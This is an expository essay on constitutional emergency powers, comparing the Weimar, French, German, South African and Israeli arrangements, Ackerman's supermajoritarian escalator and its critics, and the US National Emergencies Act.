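# Emergency Powers Inside and Outside the Law: Constitutional Accommodation and Extralegal Action

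## Emergency rule written into constitutions: Rossiter and the neo-Roman model

Most constitutions contain an emergency clause, which sets out who may declare an emergency, on what grounds, and what extra powers the government then holds. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, put the share at about nine countries in ten. France wrote the first modern clause in 1795, and Spain and the new Latin American republics followed its example. Countries with such a clause rarely abandon it permanently. The idea is much older, and its defenders usually trace it to the Roman dictatorship.

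When the Roman Republic faced an invasion or a revolt, the Senate would propose a dictator. One of the two consuls, the chief magistrates of the year, then appointed someone other than himself to supreme command for at most six months. Different people therefore identified the danger, made the appointment and held the power, and the term expired automatically. Constitution-writers have admired this arrangement ever since, perhaps more than Roman practice warrants. *Aims and Methods of Legal History*, a study of how later lawyers read the institution, concludes that informal restraints rather than formal legal ones held the dictators in check. Nothing in the office stopped Sulla and later Caesar from taking the title without the six-month limit. According to an essay from Oxford University Press, writers from Bodin to the Federalist looked at the late Republic's crises and agreed with Cicero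 that the limits on power had to be entrenched as law.

### Rossiter's argument and his eleven tests

The best-known modern case for the emergency clause is *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), by the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter. Democracies, he observes, design their institutions for peacetime. They divide power among several bodies, bind it with procedures and give citizens many rights. A war, a rebellion or an economic collapse can move faster than these institutions can respond. Rossiter argues that the government must then become stronger for a while and citizens must accept fewer rights, for the sole purpose of ending the crisis and restoring the previous order. He thought no form of government could survive if it "excludes dictatorship when the life of the nation is at stake".

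Reviewers complained that "dictatorship" was a provocative word for what Rossiter had in mind. Hilpert, in a 1950 review of *Constitutional Dictatorship*, says more plainly that the executive receives extraordinary powers to meet a crisis and the normal organs of government get them back when it ends. Because the return of powers is part of the definition, nobody can be sure during an emergency whether the country is living under a constitutional dictatorship or an ordinary one. Levinson and Balkin, in a much later article also called *Constitutional Dictatorship*, avoid this difficulty by using a definition that can be applied while the emergency lasts. They define it as a system in which some person or institution can make binding decisions and apply them "unhindered by timely legal checks". The word "timely" matters because a court ruling that arrives a year later is still a legal check.

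Rossiter compared emergency government in Rome, Weimar Germany, France under the Third Republic, Britain and the United States. He examined the procedures each country had laid down for a crisis and compared them with what its government then did. According to *Book Reviews and Notices*, a contemporary review, he drew eleven axioms from the comparison for controlling how a constitutional dictatorship begins, operates and ends.

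Three of them concern how such a regime begins. No one should start one unless the survival of the state and its constitutional order requires it. The people who will hold the power should never be the ones who decide to start it. And the act that starts it should also provide for its end.

Five of Rossiter's criteria concern the conduct of the emergency. The government should follow constitutional and legal forms whenever it uses its new powers. It should restrict rights and alter procedures only as far as the particular crisis demands. None of its measures should be permanent in character or effect. The people who run the regime should represent every part of the citizenry that wants to defend the existing order, as a wartime coalition government does and a single party governing alone does not. Finally, someone must remain answerable for every act.

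The three tests for ending emergency rule parallel those for beginning it. The people who hold the power should not decide when to give it up. Emergency rule should not outlast the crisis that justified it. When it ends, the country should return as completely as it can to the political conditions it had before.

A drafter can write some of Rossiter's rules directly into a constitution, such as the requirements that someone other than the holder of emergency powers declare the emergency and that each declaration carry an end date. Other rules are standards that someone must interpret. The government and its opponents will dispute whether an emergency is "indispensable" or whether a measure goes further than necessary, and Rossiter does not specify who settles the dispute. The structural rules therefore matter most, because the others cannot bind a person who both judges necessity and gains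 from finding it.

Hilpert objected instead that Rossiter put too many unlike things under one heading. The book treats the French state of siege, English martial law and a parliament's delegation of law-making power to ministers as forms of constitutional dictatorship. But Hilpert pointed out that delegated legislation is a long-established technique of modern industrial states, and that ministers also use it outside emergencies. He added that, by Rossiter's own definition, the United States had never had a constitutional dictatorship, except possibly in the first ninety days of Lincoln's war government. Half a century later, two political theorists made the distinction that Hilpert had found missing.

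### A separate regime or an ordinary statute

Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, divide lawful emergency government into two models. In the one they call neo-Roman, the constitution provides for a second, temporary regime. Once someone declares that the conditions for it exist, a different distribution of power takes effect, and the ordinary constitution resumes when the danger has passed. Like the Roman dictator, the holder of emergency power is meant to preserve the existing order and has no mandate to rewrite it.

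In the legislative model, parliament uses its usual procedure to pass a statute that delegates special powers to the executive. The constitution applies throughout, so there is no second regime. In a passage that Bjørnskov and Voigt quote, Ferejohn and Pasquino say the legislature's role is to monitor the use of the powers, investigate abuses, extend the powers if necessary and perhaps suspend them when the emergency ends. One of their examples is Britain, where independent commissions have examined how the executive applies anti-terrorism laws. The leading American example is the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

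Ferejohn and Pasquino thought that established democracies had largely stopped using the emergency clauses in their constitutions, even where those clauses remained, and had turned to statutes. A prime minister with a disciplined majority can pass a bill in days, so the constitutional clause saves little time. A statute can grant one power, such as longer detention for terrorist suspects, without setting aside anything else. Courts stay open and can review it in the normal way. The government also does not have to announce that the constitution is suspended, which matters a good deal to elected politicians. When gunmen attacked Paris in November 2015, the French government relied on a 1955 statute rather than the emergency article of its constitution.

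The 2020 pandemic makes the generalisation look too strong. Spain and Portugal, both established democracies by then, declared emergencies under their constitutions that March, while Germany kept to the legislative model and used its infection-protection statute. These cases suggest that the choice depends heavily on whether the constitution has a clause that fits the emergency. Spain's constitution calls for a statute on emergencies, which covers epidemics, whereas Germany's main emergency provisions deal with armed attack. Drafters have been broadening the grounds for emergency rule for decades. Among the emergency constitutions that Bjørnskov and Voigt coded, the share naming a national disaster as a ground rose from 6.9 per cent in 1950 to 37.6 per cent in 2017.

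Each model has a drawback. An emergency statute has the same rank as every other statute, so only its expiry date marks it as exceptional, and the majority that supports the government sets that date and can change it. The special power may become part of ordinary law, a process known as normalisation. Zicchittu (2026), in *Constitutional Crisis*, observes that emergency powers often become routine in this way without any explicit breach of constitutional rules, so a court or an opposition cannot point to a moment when the rules were broken.

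The neo-Roman model keeps the exception visible, but it treats an emergency as either in force or not. Real crises are seldom so clear-cut. *States of emergency as script* (2023), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, argues that governments typically roll out emergency powers over weeks, months or years, and that crises neither begin nor end neatly. It also disputes the idea that law falls silent in an emergency, because a leader who wants a state to change course suddenly has to give it new instructions, usually in the form of immense quantities of law. If this is right, a constitutional emergency with its own start and finish is partly a fiction. It may still be a useful one, because a formal declaration provides a date from which people can measure how long the emergency has lasted.

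### Three clauses compared

How useful the fiction is depends on how the emergency clause is drafted. Weimar Germany, the French Fifth Republic and the Federal Republic of Germany wrote three very different clauses, and the Federal Republic wrote its own with the failure of Weimar's in mind.

| | Weimar Article 48 (1919) | French Article 16 (1958) | German Basic Law, state of defence (1968) |
|---|---|---|---|
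| Who declares | The president, with a minister's countersignature | The president, after consulting the prime minister, the heads of both chambers and the Constitutional Council | The Bundestag, by two-thirds of the votes cast, with the consent of the Bundesrat, at the government's request |
| Who holds the powers | The president, in practice with the chancellor | The president | The federal government and the federal legislature, each with wider powers |
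| Who judges the danger | The president; courts largely deferred | The president; since 2008 the Constitutional Council can give a public opinion after 30 days | The two chambers; the Constitutional Court keeps its full jurisdiction |
| What ends it | The president, or a demand by the Reichstag to revoke the measures | The president's decision | A vote of the Bundestag by simple majority, with the Bundesrat's consent, at any time |

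Article 48 of the Weimar constitution gave the Reichstag a check on emergency power that was strong on paper. The president could take the "necessary measures" when public safety was seriously disturbed or endangered, and could suspend seven listed rights, but he had to inform the Reichstag at once and revoke any measure it objected to. In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget proposals, and President Paul von Hindenburg put them into force by emergency decree. The Reichstag voted to revoke the decree, as Article 48 allowed. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day under a different article, and reissued the measures while there was no parliament to object. In the election that followed, the Nazi party went from 12 seats to 107.

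Government by decree became normal. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while the president issued some sixty emergency decrees. On 28 February 1933, the day after the Reichstag building burned, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties, which Hitler's cabinet had requested. The decree rested on Article 48 and stayed in force until 1945.

Commentators disagree about how much of this to blame on the text. Hilpert thought that Germany's social traditions and its unending economic crisis "probably contributed more" than any lack of forms and methods in the article. The later Weimar years partly support him. After 1930 the Social Democrats, who detested Brüning's decrees, declined to vote them down because they feared what would replace him, and by mid-1932 the Nazis and Communists together held a majority of seats that could bring down any government but could not form one. No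 wording could have produced a parliament willing to govern. But conditions alone don't easily explain the episode of July 1930, when a majority voted to revoke the president's decrees and the president was able to respond by dissolving the Reichstag. Later drafters could correct that defect in the text, but many have not. As of 2017, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt, 15 per cent of emergency constitutions explicitly forbade dissolving the legislature during an emergency.

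France did correct it in Article 16, which keeps parliament in session as of right and bars the president from dissolving the National Assembly. The article also sets two conditions. There must be a serious and immediate threat to the institutions of the Republic, the nation's independence, its territory or its international commitments, and the regular functioning of the constitutional authorities must have broken down. Once the president finds both met, he may take whatever measures the circumstances demand.

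The article's only use shows what those limits still allowed. On the night of 21 April 1961 a group of generals seized Algiers to stop Charles de Gaulle from negotiating Algerian independence. De Gaulle invoked Article 16 on 23 April, although the government and parliament in Paris were functioning. The Constitutional Council, whose advice he had to seek, agreed that the conditions were met. The putsch collapsed within days, but de Gaulle kept the powers until the end of September. He used them to set up special military courts and lengthen police detention, and some of the measures stayed in force into 1962. Parliament sat throughout, as the article required, but when deputies tabled a motion of censure in September, the president of the Assembly ruled it out of order. In March 1962 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the decision to invoke the article was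 an act of state that it could not review.

So the French clause protected parliament's existence but gave it almost nothing to do. Ferejohn and Pasquino point to impeachment as the legislature's remedy against a president who oversteps, but it is so drastic that a parliament is unlikely to use it against a leader who has just put down a coup and merely kept his emergency powers too long. A constitutional amendment of 2008 added a milder check. After thirty days, the head of either chamber, or sixty members of one of them, can ask the Constitutional Council whether the conditions for emergency powers still hold, and after sixty days the Council reviews the question on its own initiative. It gives its answer in a public opinion, which cannot end the emergency regime but would at least have made de Gaulle explain himself in the summer of 1961.

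West Germany's parliament went further in separating the body that declares an emergency from the one that holds the emergency powers. It passed its emergency amendments in 1968, after a decade of argument in which Article 48 of the Weimar constitution came up often. If the country is under armed attack or imminent threat of one, the government may apply for a state of defence, but the Bundestag decides by a two-thirds majority. A government will normally need part of the opposition to reach that majority. Parliament cannot be dissolved while the state of defence lasts, and it can end the state of defence with a smaller majority than it needs to declare one. These rules are close to what Rossiter had asked for twenty years earlier, and no German government has yet used them.

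### When the declarer holds the power

Judged by the Roman model, most modern emergency clauses are closer to the French one than to the German one. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the head of state could declare an emergency under 22 of 37 emergency constitutions in 1950 (59 per cent) and 129 of 159 in 2017 (81 per cent). Much of the rise came with decolonisation, when newly independent states gave their presidents this right. The share requiring another body to approve the declaration also rose over this period, from 44 to 56 per cent. More than two in five still have no such requirement, and in some of the others the approving body is the cabinet, which is seldom independent of whoever declares the emergency.

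The 81 per cent figure somewhat overstates the problem because it covers only who signs the declaration, not who governs afterwards. In many parliamentary systems the head of state is a figurehead or a referee. Portugal's president declares a state of emergency after consulting the government and with parliament's authorisation, for no more than fifteen days at a time, and the government then carries it out. This separation between declaring an emergency and governing under it resembles the Roman model, and Portugal kept to it through many renewals in 2020 and 2021. The danger lies mainly in presidential and semi-presidential systems, where the head of state both declares the emergency and exercises the powers it confers.

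Even there, drafters can separate the two roles. In 2006 President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo proclaimed a national emergency in the Philippines and claimed the right to issue decrees and take over private utilities. The Supreme Court of the Philippines ruled that she could declare the emergency alone, but that the declaration by itself gave her none of those powers. Decrees are legislation, and the power to legislate belongs to Congress. To take over a utility she would need an emergency powers act, and without one she could not decide whether circumstances justified a takeover or when they no longer did. On this reading, a president can declare an emergency quickly but has little to gain from declaring one falsely.

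The case also shows the limit of the device. Police treated the proclamation as a grant of power, regardless of what the constitution provided. They arrested a protester without a warrant and held him for seven hours, and they searched a newspaper's offices at one in the morning. The Court condemned both acts, but only after the president had lifted the emergency.

Defenders of clauses that leave the declaration to the executive argue that someone has to act first. The executive has the intelligence reports and the troops, and it is always in session. A legislature may be scattered or under attack, and a rule that forbids any response until it meets could defeat the purpose of having a clause. The German drafters addressed this worry without leaving the declaration to the executive. If the Bundestag cannot assemble, a standing Joint Committee of 48 members decides in its place. Two-thirds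 of its members come from the Bundestag and one-third from the Bundesrat, and the Bundestag's members on it may not belong to the government. If the country is already under armed attack and even the committee cannot act, the state of defence counts as declared from the moment the attack began. The need for speed therefore justifies a first move by the executive, and perhaps a few days of unapproved power, but not five months of it.

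Another defence of emergency clauses considers what happens without them. Arribas (2025), in *Regulating European emergency powers*, argues that the European Union's lack of a comprehensive emergency framework has encouraged what he calls "creative institutional practices" whenever a crisis occurs. He concludes that the Union should adopt a constitutional emergency regime rather than a legislative one. The argument will persuade anyone who believes that governments facing real danger will act whether or not the constitution provides for it, and that drafters can only decide whether they act under rules. Katz and McCubbins, in *Constitutions of Exception*, think that provisions for suspending a constitution, which often also interrupt scheduled elections, threaten the stability of democracy. In their view, such a clause gives an ambitious president a legal route that he would otherwise have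 had to invent.

Both sides can cite Weimar, and they disagree about what a would-be autocrat would have done without Article 48. The narrower, practical lesson for drafters is that an emergency clause can survive letting the executive act first, provided that another body must soon approve any extension and that the executive can neither dismiss nor outwait that body. But approval is easy to get in the first week, when a frightened legislature will approve almost anything, and a government with a steady majority can get it again every month.

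## Renewal by rising majorities: Ackerman's escalator

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed that each approval of emergency powers should require a larger majority than the last, a rule he called the supermajoritarian escalator. He was writing two and a half years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he expected more attacks on that scale. He thought they would leave the state standing but frighten the public badly, and that after each one politicians would pass repressive laws and never repeal them. He therefore wanted emergency powers strong enough to reassure people and head off a second attack, with the escalator to end those powers within months.

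Ackerman admired the Roman dictatorship but did not want to copy it. The consuls were aristocrats who served for a single year, so Rome lost little by putting someone else in charge. A modern country chooses its most experienced politicians as president or prime minister, and Ackerman thought it would be odd to push a Churchill aside just when the country needed him. Under his proposal the ordinary executive holds the emergency powers, and the legislature decides for how long.

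### How the escalator works

Under Ackerman's proposal, the executive may declare an emergency after a major attack and act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or two weeks at most if it is not. The emergency then lapses unless a simple majority approves it. That approval lasts two or three months. Each renewal lasts two months. The first requires 60 per cent of the votes, the second 70, and every later one 80.

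In a chamber of 100 members who all vote, with a first approval of two months, the sequence looks like this:

| Time since the declaration | Votes needed to continue | Votes that end the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| First week | None; the executive acts alone | None |
| End of the first week | 51 | 50 |
| About two months | 60 | 41 |
| About four months | 70 | 31 |
| About six months, and every two months after that | 80 | 21 |

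By the sixth month, Ackerman's rule requires 80 of 100 members to vote to continue the emergency, so 21 members can end it by withholding their votes. In Germany, opponents of a state of defence have to assemble a majority to end it.

The effect of these thresholds on a government depends on how the parties divide the seats. Suppose the governing party has 55 seats and three opposition parties have 20, 15 and 10. The government can win the first vote alone. At the first renewal it needs the support of any one opposition party. At 70 per cent the smallest party no longer brings enough votes, and at 80 per cent the government needs two of the three. A governing party with 80 seats would never need another party's support.

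A government that lost a renewal vote might declare a new emergency the next morning, again needing only a simple majority. Ackerman prevents this in a footnote by lowering the threshold gradually after an emergency expires, on the same timetable on which it rose. If the failed renewal needed 80 percent, a new emergency would also need 80 percent for the next two months, then 70, then 60, and a simple majority would be enough again only after six months. If a second attack happened in the meantime, the government could probably win 80 percent without difficulty.

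Ackerman sets no maximum length for an emergency. Under Poland's constitution, as he describes it, the president can declare an emergency for up to ninety days, and the lower house can extend it once, for sixty more. Ackerman thinks this limit is a mistake, because the emergency then ends even if the danger has not, and a government that still faces a real threat will be tempted to break the law.

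### The rules around it

The escalator limits how long an emergency lasts, but a government could still declare one for bad reasons. Ackerman would allow a declaration only after an actual attack that has killed large numbers of civilians and threatens to recur on a similar scale. A "clear and present danger" would not be enough, since security services report serious threats every day and keep the evidence secret. Ackerman (2004) explained a few months later in *This Is Not a War* that he was thinking of Indira Gandhi, who declared an emergency in India in the 1970s after a court found her guilty of electoral wrongdoing.

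Ackerman was mainly concerned with the power to detain suspects without the evidence that criminal law normally requires. He assumed that the security services, having failed to foresee the attack, would at first arrest people with little information and that most of the detainees would be innocent. Because the escalator makes the government depend on opposition votes, it gives the government more reason to hide such mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and immediate access to every document. The opposition also nominates three candidates for the chair of each committee, and the governing majority picks the one it finds least objectionable. The committee decides what to publish and reports to the whole chamber before each renewal, in secret session if necessary. In a presidential system, "the opposition" means the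 party that does not hold the presidency, even if it controls the legislature. After the emergency, an inquiry that is also under opposition control has a year to report.

Ackerman's proposal gives each detainee a timetable separate from the emergency's. Soon after the arrest, a prosecutor must bring the detainee before a judge and state the grounds for suspicion on the record, although the detainee cannot yet challenge those grounds. Lawyers may visit regularly, mainly as a safeguard against torture, which Ackerman forbids absolutely. After 45 or 60 days, the prosecutor must produce hard evidence or let the detainee go, and the police may not use the emergency power to rearrest the same person immediately after release.

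Ackerman would have the security services compensate innocent detainees from their own budget. He defends this as simple justice and as a way to make officials check whom they are holding. He contrasts it with the $20,000 that Congress awarded in 1988 to each surviving Japanese-American internee, which he calculates as $3.36 a day for someone who had spent two years in a camp. He admits that agency heads may expect Congress to refund the money, which would weaken the incentive.

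Courts come last in Ackerman's design. He doubts that judges can usefully second-guess a declaration while the country is still in shock, and he would leave that decision to the legislature except in the most egregious cases. The judges' main task comes if a popular president loses a renewal by 75 votes to 25 and announces that the emergency will continue anyway. They can then rule against him without a theory of necessity, because 75 is less than the required 80. As soon as the emergency had legally ended, the constitution would also order them to start hearing habeas petitions, in which prisoners challenge the legality of their detention. Officials across the country would then have to choose between obeying the president and handing their prisoners over to the courts, and Ackerman does not promise that they would choose the courts.

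### What politicians would do

The argument for the escalator is mostly about incentives. A president who knows he will need opposition votes in two months should use his powers sparingly, since every scandal could cost him some of them. Prosecutors know that the emergency will end and leave them with hundreds of cases at once, so they have reason to investigate early and press for the release of detainees against whom they find no evidence.

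A governing party can use an emergency at election time to urge voters to rally round it. The escalator lets the opposition block this tactic by voting against renewal. If the opposition votes to continue the emergency through an election, the government can hardly claim that it alone is saving the country.

Ackerman expects the rule to help individual dissenters too. Just after an attack, a legislator who cares about civil liberties can vote for the emergency without doing any real harm, because the measure will pass regardless. Four or six months later, the same legislator can vote no, pointing to those earlier votes as proof of being tough on terrorism and praising the president for restoring calm.

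To show that enough legislators might vote against renewal, Ackerman cites the American Civil Liberties Union's scorecard for the Congress of 2001 and 2002. On the fifteen issues it covered, 115 members of the House of Representatives sided with the organisation 80 per cent of the time. Only 88 of the House's 435 members would be needed to block a renewal at the 80 per cent stage. But most votes on a scorecard carry little political risk, and a member who votes to free suspected terrorists might lose the next election.

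The USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance and policing law that Congress passed six weeks after September 11, is a better test. The House first passed it by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. Some of its provisions were due to expire after four years. In December 2005 the House voted by 251 to 174 to renew them and make most of them permanent. That is 59 per cent, just short of the escalator's first raised threshold. The Senate passed the same bill the following March by 89 to 10. Opposition therefore grew a great deal in the House but only modestly in the Senate, and this took four years, whereas Ackerman's timetable allows six months.

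### South Africa and Israel

South Africa's 1996 constitution already contained a short escalator. Under section 37, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and every later one needs the votes of at least 60 per cent of all members. The country had lived under repeated emergencies in the last years of apartheid, and Ackerman found it encouraging that a constitutional convention with that experience had arrived at the same idea as he had.

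Ackerman also saw that South Africa's escalator stopped too early. An extension needs only 240 votes in the 400-seat Assembly, and the African National Congress (ANC) had won 266 seats in the 1999 election, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own. The rule has not been amended, but it restrains the government more now than it did in 2004, because the ANC fell to 159 seats in the 2024 election and needs other parties' votes.

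Governments can also avoid the rule by using an ordinary statute. In March 2020 the South African government responded to the pandemic by declaring a national state of disaster under the Disaster Management Act of 2002, rather than a state of emergency under section 37. The act lets a minister extend a state of disaster month by month without a vote in parliament, and this one lasted until April 2022. Unlike section 37, the act did not allow the government to suspend constitutional rights, but it was enough for a national lockdown. Ackerman had foreseen the problem in his second essay, where he wrote that if other laws give the executive as much power on easier terms, it will use them and never ask for an emergency. He concluded that a legislature adopting the escalator must also cut back the rival statutes until together they grant significantly less power than the emergency regime, a condition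 he called operational primacy.

Israel has renewal votes without a rising threshold. Its parliament, the Knesset, can declare an emergency for up to a year and renew it any number of times by simple majority. Israel has been under a declared emergency since its founding in 1948. A coalition with enough seats to govern can also win the renewal vote, so the vote rarely constrains the government.

Ackerman offers the escalator to countries where large attacks are occasional, and does not claim that it would work in Israel. He doubts that clever constitutional design could hold back repression in a society that suffers attacks at the intensity of the Palestinian intifada for years. He may be conceding more than he needs to, because Israel's emergency has also continued through quieter years, when 25 of the Knesset's 120 members could have ended it under an 80 per cent rule.

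### Vague powers and a discarded constitution

Two other constitutional lawyers, Laurence Tribe of Harvard and Patrick Gudridge of the University of Miami, rejected the scheme almost entirely in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004). They first objected that Ackerman specifies how many votes an emergency needs but not what the government may do once it has them. He sometimes writes as if detention were the main power and at other times as if the list of powers were open-ended. It is also unclear whether Congress would settle the list in advance or during the crisis, or whether the executive would settle it.

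Ackerman replied by sorting the measures that his critics had mentioned. He thought the statute should cover curfews, evacuations, border controls and restricted access to sites such as reservoirs. He argued that deliberate government disinformation should be illegal at all times, since a deceived opposition cannot cast an informed vote. He found new forms of surveillance hard to classify, and tentatively suggested that the security services might have to delete the data when the emergency ended. The reply makes the proposal more specific, but it also shows that the drafting had barely begun.

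A deeper disagreement is about what happens to ordinary constitutional law in the meantime. Tribe and Gudridge see constitutional rights as a system that courts, legislatures and citizens have built up through long argument. They doubt that a drafter can take out a few pieces, such as the right to a lawyer and the ban on torture, and expect them to work alone. In *Korematsu* (1944), the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from a designated military area. Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that such a ruling would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any later government to pick up. Ackerman hopes to keep such rulings out of ordinary law by placing emergency measures in a separate compartment. Tribe and Gudridge fear that this would make a country forget how its judges once justified a terrible wrong, when remembering it helps to prevent another.

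Ackerman argues that that memory works too slowly to rely on. American judges tend to defer to the government during a crisis, and lawyers and politicians come to regret the result over the following decades. Congress took more than forty years after *Korematsu* to compensate the victims. Such a cycle can serve a country that faces a grave emergency once or twice in a lifetime, but if attacks came every few years, the next crisis would arrive before the courts had recovered from the last. His objection is therefore weaker for the United States, which suffered no attack on the scale of September 11 in the two decades that followed, than it would be for a country where large emergencies came in quick succession.

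Frequent attacks would also cause problems for Ackerman's scheme. Tribe and Gudridge point out that if a major attack came every five years and each led to six months of emergency, the country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule. Politicians would also find it hard to tell the families of a dozen people killed in a shopping mall that the attack was too small to trigger an emergency. The work that prevents terrorism, such as translating and collating intelligence, is dull and never stops. They argue that the country may need modest powers all the time rather than the sweeping powers Ackerman offers for a few months.

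Ackerman's critics expected the procedure to become an empty exercise after a few declarations. Ackerman thought this unlikely, because people wrongly detained by the police would be free to complain in public after 45 days, and legislators would keep hearing from them. His critics also cited research by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on how group discussion can push members towards more extreme views, which might make a large majority harder to break up as the votes went on. Ackerman answered that Sunstein's evidence came from juries. Jurors are new to making such decisions and deliberate in isolation, whereas politicians spend their careers listening to rival interests. This is a fair point about the evidence, but it does not show that legislators resist the pressure to conform after an attack, and the first PATRIOT Act vote in the Senate suggests that many do not.

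### Detaining people on suspicion

David Cole, a law professor and civil-liberties lawyer, objected that if detaining people on bare suspicion is wrong, it remains wrong even when 80 per cent of a legislature approves it. According to Ackerman, Cole considered it immoral to lock people up to make a "panicked public" feel better. He added that it had never worked, citing the Palmer Raids against suspected radicals after the First World War, the internment of Japanese Americans and the mass arrests that followed September 11.

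Ackerman replied that he also aimed to prevent a second attack, not only to reassure, and that Cole had ignored this aim. A group capable of one large attack may well have planned another before the first, since smuggling in people and weapons becomes much harder once the country is on alert. The security services have lists of suspects but cannot yet tell which suspects belong to the conspiracy. Detaining everyone on the lists for a few weeks might catch the few who do.

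To test whether this is immoral, Ackerman imagines that a deadly virus has escaped from a government laboratory in New Mexico. People who live nearby are somewhat more likely than others to carry it, though each person's risk is very low, and no test can detect it for sixty days. A single carrier could start an epidemic. Most people would accept a sixty-day quarantine with decent treatment and financial help. Ackerman argues that suspects on a watch list are in the same moral position, because they too are unlucky people who bear a burden so that many others can avoid a very large harm.

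The comparison answers the claim that such detention is always wrong, but it answers Cole's historical point less well. The neighbours' risk follows from the undisputed fact of where they live, whereas people are put on a watch list because officials suspect them, and in the episodes Cole names, officials suspected people largely for their politics or ancestry. Ackerman concedes that detained suspects will face hostility while quarantined neighbours would receive sympathy, but he treats this as a problem of institutional design. He also makes his moral argument conditional on detention significantly reducing the risk of further attacks. American intelligence agencies had expected a second strike after September 11, but he says that without access to secret information he cannot tell whether they were right to expect it or why it never came.

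Cole's position was less absolute than his language. In a passage that Ackerman quotes, Cole accepts that the stakes in an emergency may justify temporary detention on weaker evidence of danger than usual. Both men would therefore require some evidence and a time limit, and they disagree mostly about how little evidence is enough.

### Whether panic would defeat the reform

Adrian Vermeule, a legal scholar at Harvard, later objected that the proposal is self-defeating. Ackerman argues that frightened legislators give the executive whatever it asks for. If he is right, then after an attack they will not adopt a statute that restrains the executive, and they will repeal any that an earlier legislature adopted.

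Ackerman had seen the second half of this problem in 2004. He thought a constitutional amendment hopeless in the United States and proposed an ordinary statute, which Congress can repeal by simple majority. He imagined a renewal failing in the Senate with 75 votes for and 25 against, after which the 75 demand repeal of the whole statute, with far more votes than they need. He believed that some of them would hesitate, because extending an emergency by two months is a smaller step than abolishing the rules that limit it, and the public would notice the difference. A statute that survived one or two such attempts would gain authority. If repeal succeeded, it would at least warn the Supreme Court to look hard at whatever Congress did next.

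This reply depends on restraint by the same legislators whom Ackerman does not trust to end an emergency by ordinary vote. It is most plausible a few months after an attack, when panic has begun to fade but the government still wants its powers, and much less plausible in the first weeks. Ackerman hoped that Congress would enact the escalator in a calm period, or that the Supreme Court would force the president to bargain by rejecting his claim to detain suspects on his own authority. South Africa avoided both difficulties by adopting its escalator while it was writing a new constitution. Section 37 is part of the Bill of Rights, which parliament can amend only with two-thirds of the National Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces, so a majority large enough to renew an emergency may still be too small to abolish the rule. In 1999 the ANC won 26 more seats than it needed to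 renew an emergency and one fewer than the two-thirds it needed for an amendment.

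## Ending an emergency by statute: the US National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s, a US Senate committee began to study what would happen if the country ended the national emergency that President Harry Truman had declared in 1950 against "communist imperialism". The committee soon found three more emergencies still in effect, over a banking crisis, a postal strike and foreign trade. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers based on all four and set a procedure for future declarations. The Act is an example of Ferejohn and Pasquino's legislative model. As first passed, it let simple majorities in both chambers end an emergency without the president's consent. Congress gave up that power in 1985 and has not since managed to end an emergency that a president was determined to keep.

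### What a declaration does

The US Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers. Congress has granted them in separate statutes, many of which the president can use only after declaring a national emergency. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) counts 137 such provisions. They cover subjects from military deployment to agriculture, and some would let a president take over communications facilities, freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval or control domestic transport. None of them overrides constitutional rights, whereas many other countries' emergency clauses allow the government to suspend such rights.

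Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets them block financial transactions and freeze property in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. In practice it has become the general US law for foreign sanctions.

To declare an emergency, the president signs a proclamation or an executive order, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The 1976 Act (50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651) does not define an emergency or require evidence of one. But the president may not use an emergency power until he has named the statute that grants it, so a declaration does not give him general authority. In 2025 President Donald Trump threatened to declare an emergency to keep control of Washington's police beyond a 30-day legal limit. Goitein points out that none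 of the 137 provisions would have given him that control.

An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the preceding ninety days to continue it. The Act requires no vote and no proof that the danger persists, so the deadline mainly ends emergencies that presidents no longer need or have forgotten. *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list kept by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, includes a 2009 influenza emergency that apparently no president ended or renewed. It also notes that an emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late.

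Congress was also meant to review each emergency every six months, when each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending it. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips" with emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a Senate committee reviewed the emergency over Iran twice in 1980. Its chairman, Frank Church, had helped to lead the original inquiry. The Service found no public record of another such meeting for the next 25 years. Both chambers now read the clause as permitting a vote every six months, not requiring one.

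Even an optional vote can have some effect. In October 2005 Representative George Miller introduced the first resolution to end an emergency under the Act. President George W. Bush had declared the emergency after Hurricane Katrina to suspend wage rules on federal building contracts. Bush revoked the declaration two weeks later, just before Miller could try to force the resolution out of committee. The timing suggests that the approaching vote mattered, although some Republicans were also pressing Bush to drop the order.

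### From concurrent to joint resolution

Under the original Act, Congress could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. A committee in the first chamber had 15 days to report the resolution, and the chamber had three more to vote. The second chamber then had the same limits, so the process could take 36 days if both chambers agreed on the text. Congress copied these deadlines from the War Powers Resolution of 1973 to prevent a hostile committee or a filibuster (unlimited debate in the Senate) from blocking the measure.

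Lawyers call such a provision a legislative veto, because Congress delegates a power and keeps the right to cancel its use. The Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge had suspended his deportation. A statute allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such a suspension, and the House did so by resolution. The Court held 7–2 that the House had in effect made law, because it had changed Chadha's legal rights. The Constitution allows Congress to make law only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president.

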